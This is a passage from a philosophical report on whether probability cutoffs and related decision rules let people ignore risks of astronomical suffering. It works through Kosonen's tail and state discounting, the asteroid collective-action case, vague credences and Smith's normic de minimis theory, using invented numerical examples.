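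Kosonen thinks suffering among humans and animals may already make the overall value of the world negative, and may go on doing so. But the world may also be good on balance and stay that way, or technology may make lives much better. She finds neither possibility very unlikely, so futures worse than extinction and futures better than extinction both have probabilities above any reasonable cutoff. The Low Risks Argument then fails even if extinction is improbable.

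She anticipates the objection that a rule which keeps such improbable events misses the point of ignoring small probabilities. The objection has some force, since few people who propose a cutoff want to consider a one in 10 million risk merely because worse things are more likely. But tail discounting does prevent a tiny probability of vast stakes from dominating a decision, which was the main reason for having a cutoff.

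In this argument, s-risks and other futures worse than extinction keep extinction out of the tail, but they have fewer outcomes below them than extinction does. The worst outcome of all has none below it, so it counts only if its own probability reaches the cutoff. Kosonen's argument also doesn't require astronomical suffering. If the present world is bad on balance, its mere continuation would be worse than extinction.

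Where an s-risk ranks among possible outcomes depends on a person's values. Someone who thinks the happiness in Daniel's mixed universe outweighs the suffering may rank it among the best outcomes. If outcomes at least that good have a combined probability below the cutoff, a tail discounter who ranks it this way ignores the whole universe, including its suffering.

Kosonen considers a related worry. A tail discounter might ignore space settlement and digital minds as unlikely best cases, and without them the future might be too small to support longtermism. She replies that humanity could be numerous enough on Earth alone. With a constant population of 11 billion and 80-year lives, there would be about 12 trillion future people over 87,000 years and 140 trillion over a million years. By her figures, that is enough for preventing an AI catastrophe to do more good than distributing bednets.

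This reply doesn't work for s-risks. A population of 140 trillion is about 1,400 times the number of humans who have ever lived, but an s-risk requires far more suffering than humans and animals have ever endured on Earth, and animals have existed for hundreds of millions of years. Most proposed s-risks depend on space settlement or digital minds, so a cutoff that excluded both would leave few s-risks, although longtermism might survive. But that cutoff would have to be extraordinarily high, since even Stafforini's sceptical estimate of the chance of colonising the whole galaxy was 10 per cent.

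### Grades of severity

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, which suggests that severity and probability should go together in any estimate. An invented example shows what a cutoff does when they vary. Suppose that there are three grades of astronomical suffering, measured in arbitrary units, and that the outcomes are ranked by suffering alone:

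- The probability of at least 1 unit is one in 1,000.
- The probability of at least 1,000 units is one in 100,000.
- The probability of at least a billion units is one in 100 million.

Each grade's probability is the difference between its line and the next, so the mild grade has a probability of 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.00099. A tail discounter with a cutoff of one in a million replaces the extreme grade with the severe one, because the chance of anything at least as bad as the extreme grade is a hundred times smaller than the cutoff.

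| Grade | Units of suffering | Probability | Expected suffering, undiscounted | Expected suffering, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Severe | 1,000 | 0.00000999 | 0.00999 | 0.00999 |
| Extreme | 1 billion | 0.00000001 | 10 | 0.00001 (as if severe) |
| Total | | 0.001 | about 10.01 | about 0.011 |

A cutoff of one in a million would not exclude the risk as a whole, which has a probability of one in 1,000. But it would exclude about 99.9 per cent of the expected suffering. That suffering comes from the extreme grade, which falls below the cutoff because it accounts for only one in every 100,000 cases of astronomical suffering.

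Leaving out the tail instead of replacing it gives nearly the same result. Cutting a millionth of the probability from the bad end removes all of the extreme grade and about a tenth of the severe one. This leaves a total of 0.00099 + 0.009, or about 0.010.

Naive discounting also gives 0.011 if the person describes the risk in these three grades. But if someone divides the severe grade into 20 slightly different outcomes, each has a probability of about one in two million, so a naive discounter ignores them all and the total falls to 0.001. Dividing the mild grade into 1,000 outcomes as well reduces the total to zero. Neither division noticeably changes the total for a tail discounter.

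Other cutoffs give very different totals. With Buffon's one in 10,000, only the mild grade keeps its full severity, and the expected suffering is 0.001 units. Condorcet's cutoff gives 0.011, the same as the regulators'. With Tarsney's or Monton's, nothing drops out and the total is about 10, or 10,000 times the total with Buffon's. Even if s-risks in general pass Buffon's, Condorcet's and Monton's cutoffs, we can't tell how much they matter without knowing which of the three is right.

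The probabilities matter just as much. If the extreme grade were a hundred times more likely, it would reach the cutoff of one in a million, and the discounted total would rise from about 0.011 units to about 1,000. Just below one in a million, the total would still be about 0.011. A hundredfold error is easy to make, since two people who multiplied reasonable guesses about an AI takeover could differ by a factor of a thousand. Beckstead and Thomas find it untenable that, on this view, a risk that 10^80 people will suffer for a year, with a probability very slightly below the cutoff, is no worse than a risk that one person will suffer for an hour, with a probability very slightly above it.

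Replacing the extreme grade with the severe one also affects which precautions seem worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard can't prevent astronomical suffering but would limit the extreme grade to 1,000 units. Without discounting, it removes almost all the expected suffering, reducing the total from about 10 units to 0.011. For a tail discounter with a cutoff of one in a million, the total is 0.011 with or without the safeguard. If the safeguard is free, the two options are tied, and the person chooses it for its better full expected value. If it costs anything, the person turns it down. This is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the best way to reduce s-risks is to make the worst ones less severe.

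The amount left after discounting may still be enormous, however. If one unit is a thousand times all the suffering in Earth's history, then 0.011 units is 11 times all of it. A cutoff of one in a million therefore stops the concern from growing without limit as people imagine larger disasters, but still leaves this s-risk as more than a minor concern.

The same limit applies to the mugger. Kosonen notes that a tail discounter may have to take his offer seriously if there is a non-negligible chance of an equally large payoff from another source, because payoffs of that size are then normal outcomes. The same goes for threats. In the example, suffering of up to 1,000 units is normal, so a threat of 1,000 units counts even at a probability of one in 10^16. But its expected suffering is only 10^-13 units, and the mugger gains nothing by raising the threat to 10^30 units, since a tail discounter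 would still treat it as 1,000.

Showing that s-risks in general are probable enough to pass a cutoff therefore doesn't show that the most extreme scenarios are. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites the number of possible routes to show that the probability isn't negligible, and the size of the future population to show how much is at stake. Both points may be right, but the probability and the stakes have to be for the same grade of outcome. Multiplying the one in 1,000 chance of any astronomical suffering by the billion units of the extreme grade gives an expected toll of a million units. The correct figure is about 10 without a cutoff and about 0.011 with a cutoff of one in a million.

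## The probability that one person's effort prevents the outcome

So far, this report has compared the cutoffs with the probability that astronomical suffering happens at all. Someone deciding how to spend a career or a donation may care about a different probability, that of the career or donation preventing it. As in the earlier example of the researcher, this probability can be far below a cutoff even when the probability of the outcome is above it.

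Thornley uses a story to argue that we should look at how much an action changes the probability of an outcome. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley tells a passer-by that he can make the coin land heads, and will do so in return for the passer-by's wallet. The passer-by objects that this sounds like Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50 per cent. That is no reason to pay, because paying is no more likely to change the result than it was in Bostrom's story.

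So showing that s-risks are fairly probable isn't enough to defend work on them. But the story doesn't show that every act with a tiny chance of mattering is foolish, which anyone who applies the cutoff to the probability of making a difference has to believe.

### What a donation buys

Kosonen works through the numbers for extinction, using an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Their imaginary donor, Shivani, has $10,000. She could give it to a charity that distributes bednets, which would save 2.5 lives on average, or she could spend it on reducing the risk of extinction. For AI, Kosonen uses the conservative estimate of one in 1,000 already mentioned, and assumes that $1 billion of safety work would lower this risk by 1 per cent of itself. The billion then buys a reduction of

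0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Shivani's $10,000 is a 100,000th of the billion. If it has a proportional effect, it lowers the probability by

0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001,

or one in 10 billion.

The probabilities are even smaller for other causes. Kosonen puts the risk of an extinction-level pandemic at one in 22,000 and assumes that $250 billion would cut that risk by 1 per cent, so $10,000 would lower it by about one in 50 trillion. Her figure for a donation to asteroid detection is one in 33,000 trillion, which is about a third of the credence Pascal gives the mugger's story and below even Monton's cutoff.

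These figures are for extinction, and money might do more or less against an s-risk. But suppose, as an illustration, that an s-risk also has a probability of one in 1,000 and that $1 billion would also lower that probability by a relative 1 per cent. Whether the cutoffs exclude the s-risk then depends on which probability a person compares with them.

| Event | Probability | Cutoffs that exclude it | Cutoffs that count it |
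|---|---|---|---|
| The s-risk happens | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 (borderline) and all smaller ones |
| $1 billion prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and Buffon's | Daniel Bernoulli's (borderline), Condorcet's, the regulators' and all smaller ones |
| $10,000 prevents it | 1 in 10 billion | All of those down to Tarsney's and Sotala's | The forum commenter's 1 in 10 billion (borderline), Monton's and Borel's for the Earth and the cosmos |

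Without a cutoff, the donation looks extremely valuable. If the s-risk would have 10^20 victims, a one-in-10-billion chance of preventing it spares 10 billion victims in expectation. Under the regulators' cutoff or Tarsney's, the donation is worth nothing.

On these assumptions, each dollar lowers the probability by one in 100 trillion. A donor would need $100 million to reach the regulators' cutoff and $100,000 to reach Tarsney's, but only five cents to reach Monton's. A very rich person would therefore have a reason to donate that people of ordinary means lack, even if thousands of them together gave the same amount. Kosonen accepts that some large donors probably can make a non-negligible difference.

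She adds that some people might also do so by working on the problem directly. If the 50 or so people who work explicitly on s-risks lowered a one in 1,000 risk by 1 per cent of itself over their careers, each would reduce the probability by about one in 5 million on average. That is below the regulators' cutoff but 200 times Tarsney's. The next person to join might do better than average, because the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the best opportunities in a neglected field are less likely to have been taken. Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to matter, partly because most people are only about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. He gives no figure, though, and being able to reach such people through acquaintances doesn't mean being able to change what they do.

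### The no-difference argument

Kosonen gives the name "No Difference Argument" to the claim that people should ignore the possibility of preventing an existential catastrophe because their chance of making the difference is so small. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, she says she finds it stronger than the arguments that the risks are too low or the future too small. Applied to the illustration, it divides the possibilities into three:

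- Astronomical suffering happens whatever Shivani does. This has a probability of about one in 1,000.
- Astronomical suffering happens unless she donates. This has a probability of one in 10 billion.
- Astronomical suffering doesn't happen, whatever she does. This has a probability of about 999 in 1,000.

If Shivani uses a cutoff of one in a million, she ignores the middle possibility. Her donation makes no difference in the other two, but bednets save lives in both, so she buys bednets. Kosonen calls this state discounting, because it ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes.

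A tail discounter, who ignores only the most extreme outcomes, would reach a different conclusion. Shivani's donation lowers the probability of astronomical suffering from 0.001 to 0.0009999999. Both probabilities are about a thousand times the cutoff, so the suffering counts whether or not she donates, and so does the small reduction in its probability. A person can therefore accept a cutoff and still reject the no-difference argument.

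It is also unclear what counts as one state in state discounting, much as it is unclear what counts as one outcome in naive discounting. Kosonen thinks it is arbitrary to treat all the ways a catastrophe might happen as one state, since some would be worse than others. But under the cutoff, anyone who separates these ways finely enough must ignore even a 1 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe.

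Keeping the three-way division leads to another problem. Kosonen imagines that an AI catastrophe has a probability of 5 per cent and that Shivani's cutoff is 2 per cent, which is implausibly high but keeps the numbers simple. She has three options:

- The malaria charity saves two lives and leaves the risk at 5 per cent.
- Pure safety work saves nobody now but lowers the risk to 3 per cent.
- A mixed programme saves one life and lowers the risk to 4 per cent.

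Shivani prefers pure safety work to the malaria charity, because a difference of two percentage points reaches the cutoff. She prefers the malaria charity to the mixed programme, because she ignores a difference of one point and the charity saves two lives rather than one. But she also prefers the mixed programme to pure safety work, because she again ignores one point and the programme saves one life rather than none. So whichever option she picks, she prefers another.

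Someone who uses state discounting could avoid cyclic preferences by comparing every option with doing nothing. Kosonen shows that this can also go wrong if the person groups states by how good the results are. In Kosonen's example, two space programmes have identical results except in one event, where the first lets humanity survive for five billion years and the second for two billion. State discounting favours the second programme, although it is never better and is worse in that event.

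These are serious faults in a general rule for making decisions, but they may not trouble someone who feels that one chance in 10 billion is too small to act on without defending any general rule.

### The asteroid

Kosonen objects to the no-difference argument mainly because of what happens when many people follow it. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and will almost certainly hit unless stopped. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one has a small downside.

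Suppose there are 10 million systems, each with an independent one in a million chance of stopping the asteroid. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000,

which is about 99.995 per cent. But no single operator has more than a one in a million chance of making the difference. Operators who apply Buffon's cutoff to that chance see a certain cost and no benefit, so none of them fires and the asteroid hits. Derek Parfit called such situations Each-We Dilemmas. Each person does better by the standards of a theory, and together they do worse by those same standards. Selfishness isn't the problem, since every operator may want only to save the Earth.

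Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would tell the operators to fire because a tiny chance of saving billions of people has a high expected value. They make the same argument for doing one's part against climate change or factory farming. Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that this argument fails in some unusual cases, such as those that involve infinities. Someone who applies a cutoff to the difference one person makes to the probability can't use the argument in ordinary cases either, if enough people are involved.

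The asteroid defences are unrealistic, as Kosonen says, but Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that airline safety and voting have the same structure. So do petitions, he says, since a single signature hardly ever makes one succeed. He adds that a well-designed safety system should survive any one person's mistake, so it should not need any one person to save it. A small individual contribution may therefore be a sign that the system works. Kokotajlo (2018) concludes that it is difficult to find a view that undermines the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also undermining seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

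Someone made the comparison in reply to Thornley by asking, *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* Another reader objected that every voter helps to maintain democracy, whoever wins. A third pointed out that vote totals can influence policy even if no single vote decides the result. If so, a voter is almost certain to achieve something small, which may not be true of a donor trying to prevent an s-risk. But work on s-risks might also make the suffering less severe even if it doesn't prevent it.

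Another commenter contrasts devoting a career to a tiny chance with taking easy precautions such as wearing a seat belt. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't support a cutoff, because someone who wears a seat belt but won't change careers is weighing a small probability against the effort involved, as people who maximise expected value do.

In a comment on Lewis's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell imagines elections of different sizes. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is about one in *N*, and the result affects *N* people, voting seems about equally worthwhile whatever *N* is. But a cutoff would make the case for voting depend on the size of the electorate.

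The asteroid is almost certain to hit, so the operators together can make an enormous difference. But if an s-risk has a probability of one in 1,000, even everyone working together can't lower it by more than that. If the probability is only one in 10 million, as a sceptic might think, a perfect collective effort would still reduce it by less than the regulators' cutoff. The asteroid case is therefore a good reply to people who say that s-risks are fairly likely but that one person can do nothing about them. It doesn't answer people who think s-risks themselves are too improbable to count.

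### Counting everyone's effort together

Kosonen thinks that anyone who ignores small probabilities has to avoid Each-We Dilemmas by asking whether the whole group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference, which she calls Collective Difference-Making. In one version, people choose a cutoff low enough that the dilemmas don't arise. In another, they add up the chances in everyone's choices and ignore none of them if the total is above the cutoff. Monton and Smith already do something similar for one person's repeated choices over a lifetime.

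In the illustration, Shivani would consider the $1 billion instead of her own $10,000. The collective probability of preventing the s-risk is then one in 100,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff but ten times the regulators'. If the effect stayed proportional, $10 billion would raise the probability to Buffon's cutoff.

This doesn't oblige everyone to pay the mugger. Kosonen imagines a vast number of people who all receive his offer. The chance that anyone gets the happy days is about the same whether one person pays or all of them do, because it depends on whether the mugger has magical powers. Each defence system that fires, however, is a separate chance of success. Work on s-risks probably falls in between. Several research projects may fail for unrelated reasons, but they will all fail if they share a mistaken idea of how astronomical suffering would come about.

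Kosonen argues that the no-difference argument fails whether or not Collective Difference-Making is acceptable. If it is, Shivani should count the collective probability, which is not negligible. If it isn't, people who ignore small probabilities will sometimes let the asteroid hit, which makes their view implausible.

A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Kosonen's paper, rejects the collective probability on act-consequentialist grounds. Act-consequentialism says the right act is the available one with the best results, so Shivani should compare how well the world is likely to go if she donates $10,000 and if she keeps it. She can't choose that everyone together spends $1 billion, because she has too little influence over what other people do. The collective probability describes that unavailable option, and she can't work it out from the two options she has.

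The commenter is right that the collective probability has no place in act-consequentialism. But an act-consequentialist who maximises expected value doesn't need it, since even a one in 10 billion chance counts. The problem arises only for act-consequentialists who also ignore small differences. They can say that they are not responsible for what other people do, but then they must accept that 10 million well-meaning operators would be right to let the asteroid hit, which counts heavily against a rule meant to avoid absurd decisions.

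Kosonen also mentions views on which an individual has a reason to do their part even if it makes no difference. Some philosophers hold that groups have reasons to act, and that these can give reasons to their members. Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a result without deciding it, as long as it is still open whether the result will happen and whether enough people will act. This seems to describe work on s-risks quite well, although Kosonen doubts that Nefsky would apply it to the asteroid. These views don't answer the commenter's objection, because they add reasons that don't come from the results of the individual's own act.

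Another difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether children, animals, aliens or AI systems count. If Shivani counts only people alive today, she may face a dilemma with future generations, who may also be able to prevent an s-risk. If she counts everyone who will ever face a similar choice, she may never ignore a small probability, and the cutoff would have no effect. What she should do would also depend on choices in distant places that she can't affect. For example, whether an operator on a remote planet should fire might depend on whether enough other planets had asteroids of their own.

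### Rules and evidence

Two other theories would let a person take everyone's actions into account without a special principle for small probabilities. Under rule utilitarianism, people should follow the rules that would have the best results if people in general accepted them. A rule of standing down whenever one's own chance of making a difference is small would let the asteroid hit, so the operators should fire. Kosonen presumes that under this theory Shivani should also help reduce existential risks, and the same would hold for s-risks if a general effort reduced them.

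The commenter doubts that it matters what would happen if everyone followed the same procedure, since nobody gets to choose other people's procedures. Adopting a rule on that basis could also lead to worse results by one's own standards. The commenter cites the philosopher Joseph Mendola's argument that no theory can pass such a test in every imaginable case, because aliens might punish people for following whichever theory they hold. This argument isn't decisive, as the commenter partly concedes, because a rule can still be better for avoiding disaster in realistic cases.

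Under evidential decision theory, the best act is the one with the best expected results given that the person has chosen it. Causal decision theory, its main rival, counts only what the act causes. Suppose an operator thinks that the other operators reason much as she does. Before deciding, she gives a 50 per cent chance that nearly all of them will fire and a 50 per cent chance that hardly any will. If learning that she had chosen to fire would raise the first figure to 60 per cent, her firing is associated with a rise of roughly ten points in the chance that the Earth survives, although she causes almost none of that rise.

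The effect for Shivani depends on how strongly her choice is evidence of what other donors will do. If 100,000 people are in her position and all of them would choose as she does, her donation is evidence of $1 billion in total donations and a reduction in risk of one in 100,000. If it is evidence of only 100 extra donations, the reduction is one in 100 million, which is still below the regulators' cutoff. Kosonen says that the theory doesn't solve the dilemma if the evidence is too weak. The commenter is very sceptical that the theory makes enough difference among people on Earth, but thinks it might if there are similar decision-makers across a vast or infinite multiverse. Defending the cutoff this way would rely on another uncertain claim, although the cutoff was meant to spare people from such speculation.

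### Work that could make things worse

The arithmetic so far leaves out the chance that a person's effort does harm. One of Thornley's commenters points out that a small chance of averting an AI catastrophe comes with a small chance of causing one. The commenter says that most people in the field think some of its respected projects are raising the risk, but they disagree about which ones. Thornley agrees that anyone entering the field should count both chances.

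The same applies to s-risks. The difference an act makes is the chance that it prevents astronomical suffering minus the chance that it causes it. If a donation has a 10 in 100 billion chance of preventing it and a 9 in 100 billion chance of causing it, the donation reduces the risk by only 1 in 100 billion. If the two chances are reversed, the donation makes astronomical suffering more likely. We would need to know both chances very accurately to tell which is larger, and nobody knows either of them even roughly.

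Work against extinction can raise the probability of astronomical suffering. For example, if $1 billion lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and one in 100 of the futures it saves contains astronomical suffering, the spending adds one in 10 million to the probability of such suffering. But if the extinction would have been caused by an AI system that might also have caused astronomical suffering, the spending removes some risk too, and its net effect could be to raise or lower the probability.

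The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that targeted work, such as designing AI systems that are less likely to get into destructive conflicts, may be safer than broad work, as long as it avoids changing many features of the future at once. Broad work, such as promoting stable political institutions or norms against risking vast suffering, could improve a wider range of futures but has more ways to go wrong. Another approach is to leave future people better able to deal with s-risks, since they will know more about what causes them. These approaches may improve the odds, but any given project could still do more harm than good.

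If the cutoff applies to the difference one person makes, someone who ignores a one in 10 billion chance of preventing astronomical suffering must also ignore a one in 10 billion chance of causing it. If 100,000 careless researchers each ran a separate risk of that size, they would together add one in 100,000 to the probability, as much as the $1 billion was supposed to remove.

Adding everyone's chances together doesn't remove the uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms, either. A missile that misses the asteroid does no harm, so the operators can be sure another launch won't make things worse. But if most work on s-risks were misguided, more of it would do more damage, and the collective probability would be the probability of causing the suffering.

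## Cutoffs based on weak evidence or abnormality

Some philosophers think there is reason to leave a remote possibility out of a decision when nobody can estimate its probability well, whatever the best guess is. Others would leave it out if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need some special explanation if it happened. On either approach, a person might be free to ignore an s-risk even if its probability is well above Buffon's cutoff.

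### Known chances and competing models

Rethink Priorities uses roulette to separate two sources of a probability. At a well-run casino, the wheel has 38 equally likely pockets and 18 of them are red, so the chance of red is 18/38, or about 47 per cent. The gambler knows how the game works and is unsure only where the ball will land. At an unfamiliar casino, the gambler may also be unsure about the wheel. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is fair and a 50 per cent chance that someone has rigged it to land on black every time, her credence in red is

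0.5 × 0.4737 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2368.

The 24 per cent figure for red is an average of what two models of the wheel imply, weighted by how strongly she believes each. No wheel in the example lands on red that often.

The chance of a hundred tails in a row in the St. Petersburg game is like the chance at the well-run casino, because everyone knows how a fair coin behaves. Pascal's credence in the mugger is different, because he has no model in which one mugger in 10 quadrillion has magical powers, only a strong belief that the story is false. Credences in s-risks are also credences about which model is true. Someone who puts the chance of an s-risk at one in 1,000 is averaging over very different pictures of the future, including some in which computer minds can suffer and some in which they can't.

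Rethink Priorities thinks it is much easier to justify ignoring a low, vague credence than a low known chance. The operators of the asteroid defences know that each system has a one in a million chance of success. Their only reason to ignore it would be that such a small chance doesn't matter, and the asteroid example shows that it does. Someone with a vague credence could instead argue that the evidence is too poor to guide a decision.

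### How finely evidence can distinguish

Rethink Priorities compares evidence to a microscope, which can distinguish two things only if they are far enough apart. Weather forecasters may be able to tell a 10 per cent chance of rain from a 30 per cent chance, but perhaps not 11 per cent from 12. Physicists at CERN can test very precise predictions about how particles decay, but evidence about the next hundred years is much coarser.

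If the evidence only places a probability within some margin of a figure, a person doesn't have to decide as if they knew it more precisely. They may treat 0.50001 as 0.5, and for the same reason they may treat 0.00001 as zero. The cutoff is the point below which the evidence can't distinguish a small probability from zero, so it varies with the subject. A physicist may have to consider a decay with a one in a billion chance of happening, while someone thinking about the distant future may ignore possibilities that seem much more likely.

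This answers part of the complaint that cutoffs are arbitrary, since nobody has to choose between one in a million and one in a billion. But Rethink Priorities gives no number for the limit of resolution in any field, and it admits that a choice remains about how poor the evidence must be. For example, it is unclear whether someone may ignore a probability if they are 75 per cent confident that it is above the level that would change their decision.

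The limit also doesn't explain why people should treat a vague probability as zero instead of using their best guess. Monton, who calls such probabilities "amorphous", gives one reason. Suppose a mugger promises a billion dollars for a wallet containing one dollar, and a second mugger might appear and offer two billion to anyone who still has a wallet. Whether to pay the first mugger depends on whether his prize is more than twice as likely as the second, and nobody can compare such tiny probabilities that precisely. Monton thinks people should ignore all such possibilities, and he prefers that life-changing decisions not depend on tiny adjustments in the probabilities.

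That preference for stable decisions doesn't favour ignoring s-risks. With 10^20 victims, a person who maximises expected value gives the risk great weight whether their credence is one in 1,000 or one in 10 million. A person with a cutoff of one in a million would consider the risk at the first credence and ignore it at the second. The drawback is that the maximiser's stability comes from the size of the stakes, so even at a credence of one in 10^15, the expected toll would still be 100,000 victims.

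### Whether a vague range permits ignoring s-risks

Suppose the evidence is too weak to distinguish a probability of one in 1,000 from one of one in 10 million. Someone who treats the two figures as rival models, as the gambler did, can't ignore the risk on the grounds that the figure is meaningless, because their credence depends almost entirely on the higher one. With equal confidence in each, it is about one in 2,000. To get below one in a million, they would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the lower figure, and such weak evidence can't make them that sure.

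A person can reply that they have no idea how to weight the models. Some philosophers think that poor evidence calls for an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Here the range would be one in 10 million to one in 1,000. According to Rethink Priorities, philosophers disagree about how to act on a range. Elga and Dorr argue that any workable rule has to settle on some estimate, so the range ends up functioning as a single number. Using the midpoint again gives about one in 2,000. Rinard thinks it is indeterminate whether an act is permissible if it looks right on some credences in the range and wrong on others. Moss would let a person adopt any credence in the range for practical reasons and a different one in another situation. Lennertz compares this to a physicist who assumes a frictionless surface for a calculation without believing that one exists.

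Moss's view is the most useful to someone who wants to ignore s-risks, but it doesn't let them treat the probability as zero, because zero isn't in the range. They could act on one in 10 million and then apply a cutoff of one in a million, though that would be an ordinary probability cutoff. They could also extend the range down to zero by including a model on which astronomical suffering is impossible. But Rethink Priorities points out that if the world is deterministic, the true chance of any event that doesn't happen is zero. Anyone who takes determinism seriously will therefore have zero in almost every range, and could ignore even the possibility that a tossed coin lands heads.

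Whether to round an uncertain probability down to zero also depends on which mistake would be worse. Rethink Priorities imagines a missile whose chance of stopping an asteroid lies somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. It calls rounding this down to zero "reckless" and suggests acting on a higher figure in the range, because overestimating the chance wastes the price of a missile, while underestimating it gives up a chance to save the Earth. The argument is stronger for s-risks, where the top of the range is one in 1,000, or 900,000 times higher. Rounding down is acceptable when the error would do little harm, but ignoring an s-risk could allow astronomical suffering, so uncertainty across that range is no reason to treat the risk as zero.

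The epistemic argument does better when remote possibilities point in opposite directions. Rethink Priorities supposes that the missile has a one in a billion chance of success, a one in 5 billion chance of being stolen by terrorists who want the asteroid to hit, and a one in 2 billion chance of saving a humanity whose future is so full of suffering that the impact would have been a mercy. If the stakes are equal, the balance in favour of firing is

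1/1,000,000,000 − 1/5,000,000,000 − 1/2,000,000,000 = 3/10,000,000,000.

If the last chance were twice as high, the balance would be against firing. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of two, and a mistake either way would be equally serious.

A donor choosing an s-risk project is often in this position, since the project might prevent astronomical suffering or help to cause it. If the evidence can't show which is more likely, the donor can reasonably leave both chances out of the decision. But Rethink Priorities doesn't think vague probabilities are always useless. It cites Monton's example of a philanthropist who must spend a large sum quickly or lose it, and who does better to act on a rough guess than to do nothing. So the epistemic defence gives donors good reason to be wary of particular projects but little reason to dismiss the risk those projects address.

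Using a cutoff based on weak evidence to dismiss s-risks would also have a perverse effect. The evidence about s-risks is coarse partly because few people have studied them. If coarse evidence made the risk ignorable, nobody would have a reason to fund research that could make the evidence finer, and the risk would stay ignorable however large it was.

### Risks that would need explaining

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, proposed measuring a risk by how normal it would be for the event to happen. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes took an hour, that would be abnormal, because there would have to be an explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. In poker, an opponent will rarely hold a hand that beats three of a kind, but it isn't abnormal when she does, because it needs no explanation beyond bad luck.

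Martin Smith (not the Nick Smith who argued for a margin around zero) based a cutoff on this idea in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. He ignores the risk of a fatal accident when he takes a short drive to the shops, and believes he is entitled to. He contrasts the drive with a lottery in which someone picks a revolver at random from a very large number, only one of which has a single bullet in it, spins the cylinder and fires at an innocent person. With enough revolvers, the victim is less likely to die than someone is to die because of the drive. Yet it would be outrageous to ignore the risk to the victim. A death on the drive would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but in the lottery some chamber has to come up, and the loaded one needs no more explanation than any other. A probability cutoff that excluded the risk from the drive would also exclude the risk from the lottery.

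His theory gives every possible state of the world a degree of abnormality, ab(*S*), which is a whole number from 0 upwards. The most normal states have degree 0. An impossible state has an infinite degree. The other rule concerns alternatives:

ab(*X* or *Y*) = the smaller of ab(*X*) and ab(*Y*).

To explain why one of two things happened, it is enough to explain the one that needs less explaining. A person then chooses a threshold *t* and may ignore every state whose degree is above it. If *N* is the claim that none of the ignored states is the actual one, the value of an act *A* is

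NDEU(*A*) = Σ Pr(*S* | *N*) × *u*(*A*, *S*),

where Pr(*S* | *N*) is the probability of state *S* given *N*, *u*(*A*, *S*) is the utility of doing *A* in that state, and Σ means adding up the results for all the states. NDEU stands for "normic de minimis expected utility". Abnormality decides which states stay in the calculation, while probability still decides how much weight each of them gets.

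Here is an invented example with a threshold of 2. A precaution costs 1 unit of utility and would prevent a disaster.

| State | Probability | Abnormality | Utility without the precaution | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 0.98 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Mediocre future | 0.019 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Disaster | 0.001 | 3 | −1,000,000 | −1 |

The ordinary expected utility is about −990 without the precaution and 8.8 with it. If the person ignores the disaster, it is about 9.8 without the precaution and 8.8 with it, so skipping the precaution looks better. Under a probability cutoff of one in a million, this disaster would count and the precaution would be clearly worthwhile. But if the disaster had an abnormality of 2 or less, the person would have to count it even at a probability of one in 10^50.

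Smith allows people to maximise either ordinary expected utility or the version that leaves out abnormal states. So his theory could at most permit someone to ignore s-risks, and could not show that people who work on them are irrational.

Under the rule for alternatives, dividing a normal risk into smaller parts leaves at least one part as normal as the whole, so nobody can make a risk ignorable by describing it more finely. The rule also means that a hundred ways to reach astronomical suffering, each with degree 3, together have degree 3. The argument that s-risks could arise in many separate ways therefore makes no difference here, though it matters under a probability cutoff.

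Smith admits that this second effect can look wrong. He imagines a damaged building whose roof will fall if any one of its 20 supports fails, though workers have tested each support carefully. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that the roof falls is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. But its collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support, so a prospective tenant might be allowed to ignore it. Smith left the problem open. In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026), he replies to two critics who hold that risks add up, but claims only that reinterpreting the theory avoids their criticisms "to an extent".

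The theory also doesn't solve the St. Petersburg paradox, the puzzle that first led to cutoffs. Every sequence of fair coin flips is as normal as any other, so nobody may ignore the long runs, and the game's expected value remains infinite.

### Three objections and Smith's replies

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, who had rejected every kind of cutoff in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), raised three objections to the theory. Smith replies to each in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

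One objection is that a person could choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose one act yields 1 unit of utility in each of three states, and another yields 1 in two of them and −1 in the third. If the third state is abnormal enough to ignore, the acts tie and the person may pick the worse one. Smith notes that any theory with a cutoff faces this objection. He could accept the result, but he also suggests breaking ties by ordinary expected utility, as Kosonen's tail discounting does. This rule selects the safer of two AI system designs that differ only in that one carries an abnormal s-risk, but it doesn't apply if the safer design costs slightly more, because the two no longer tie.

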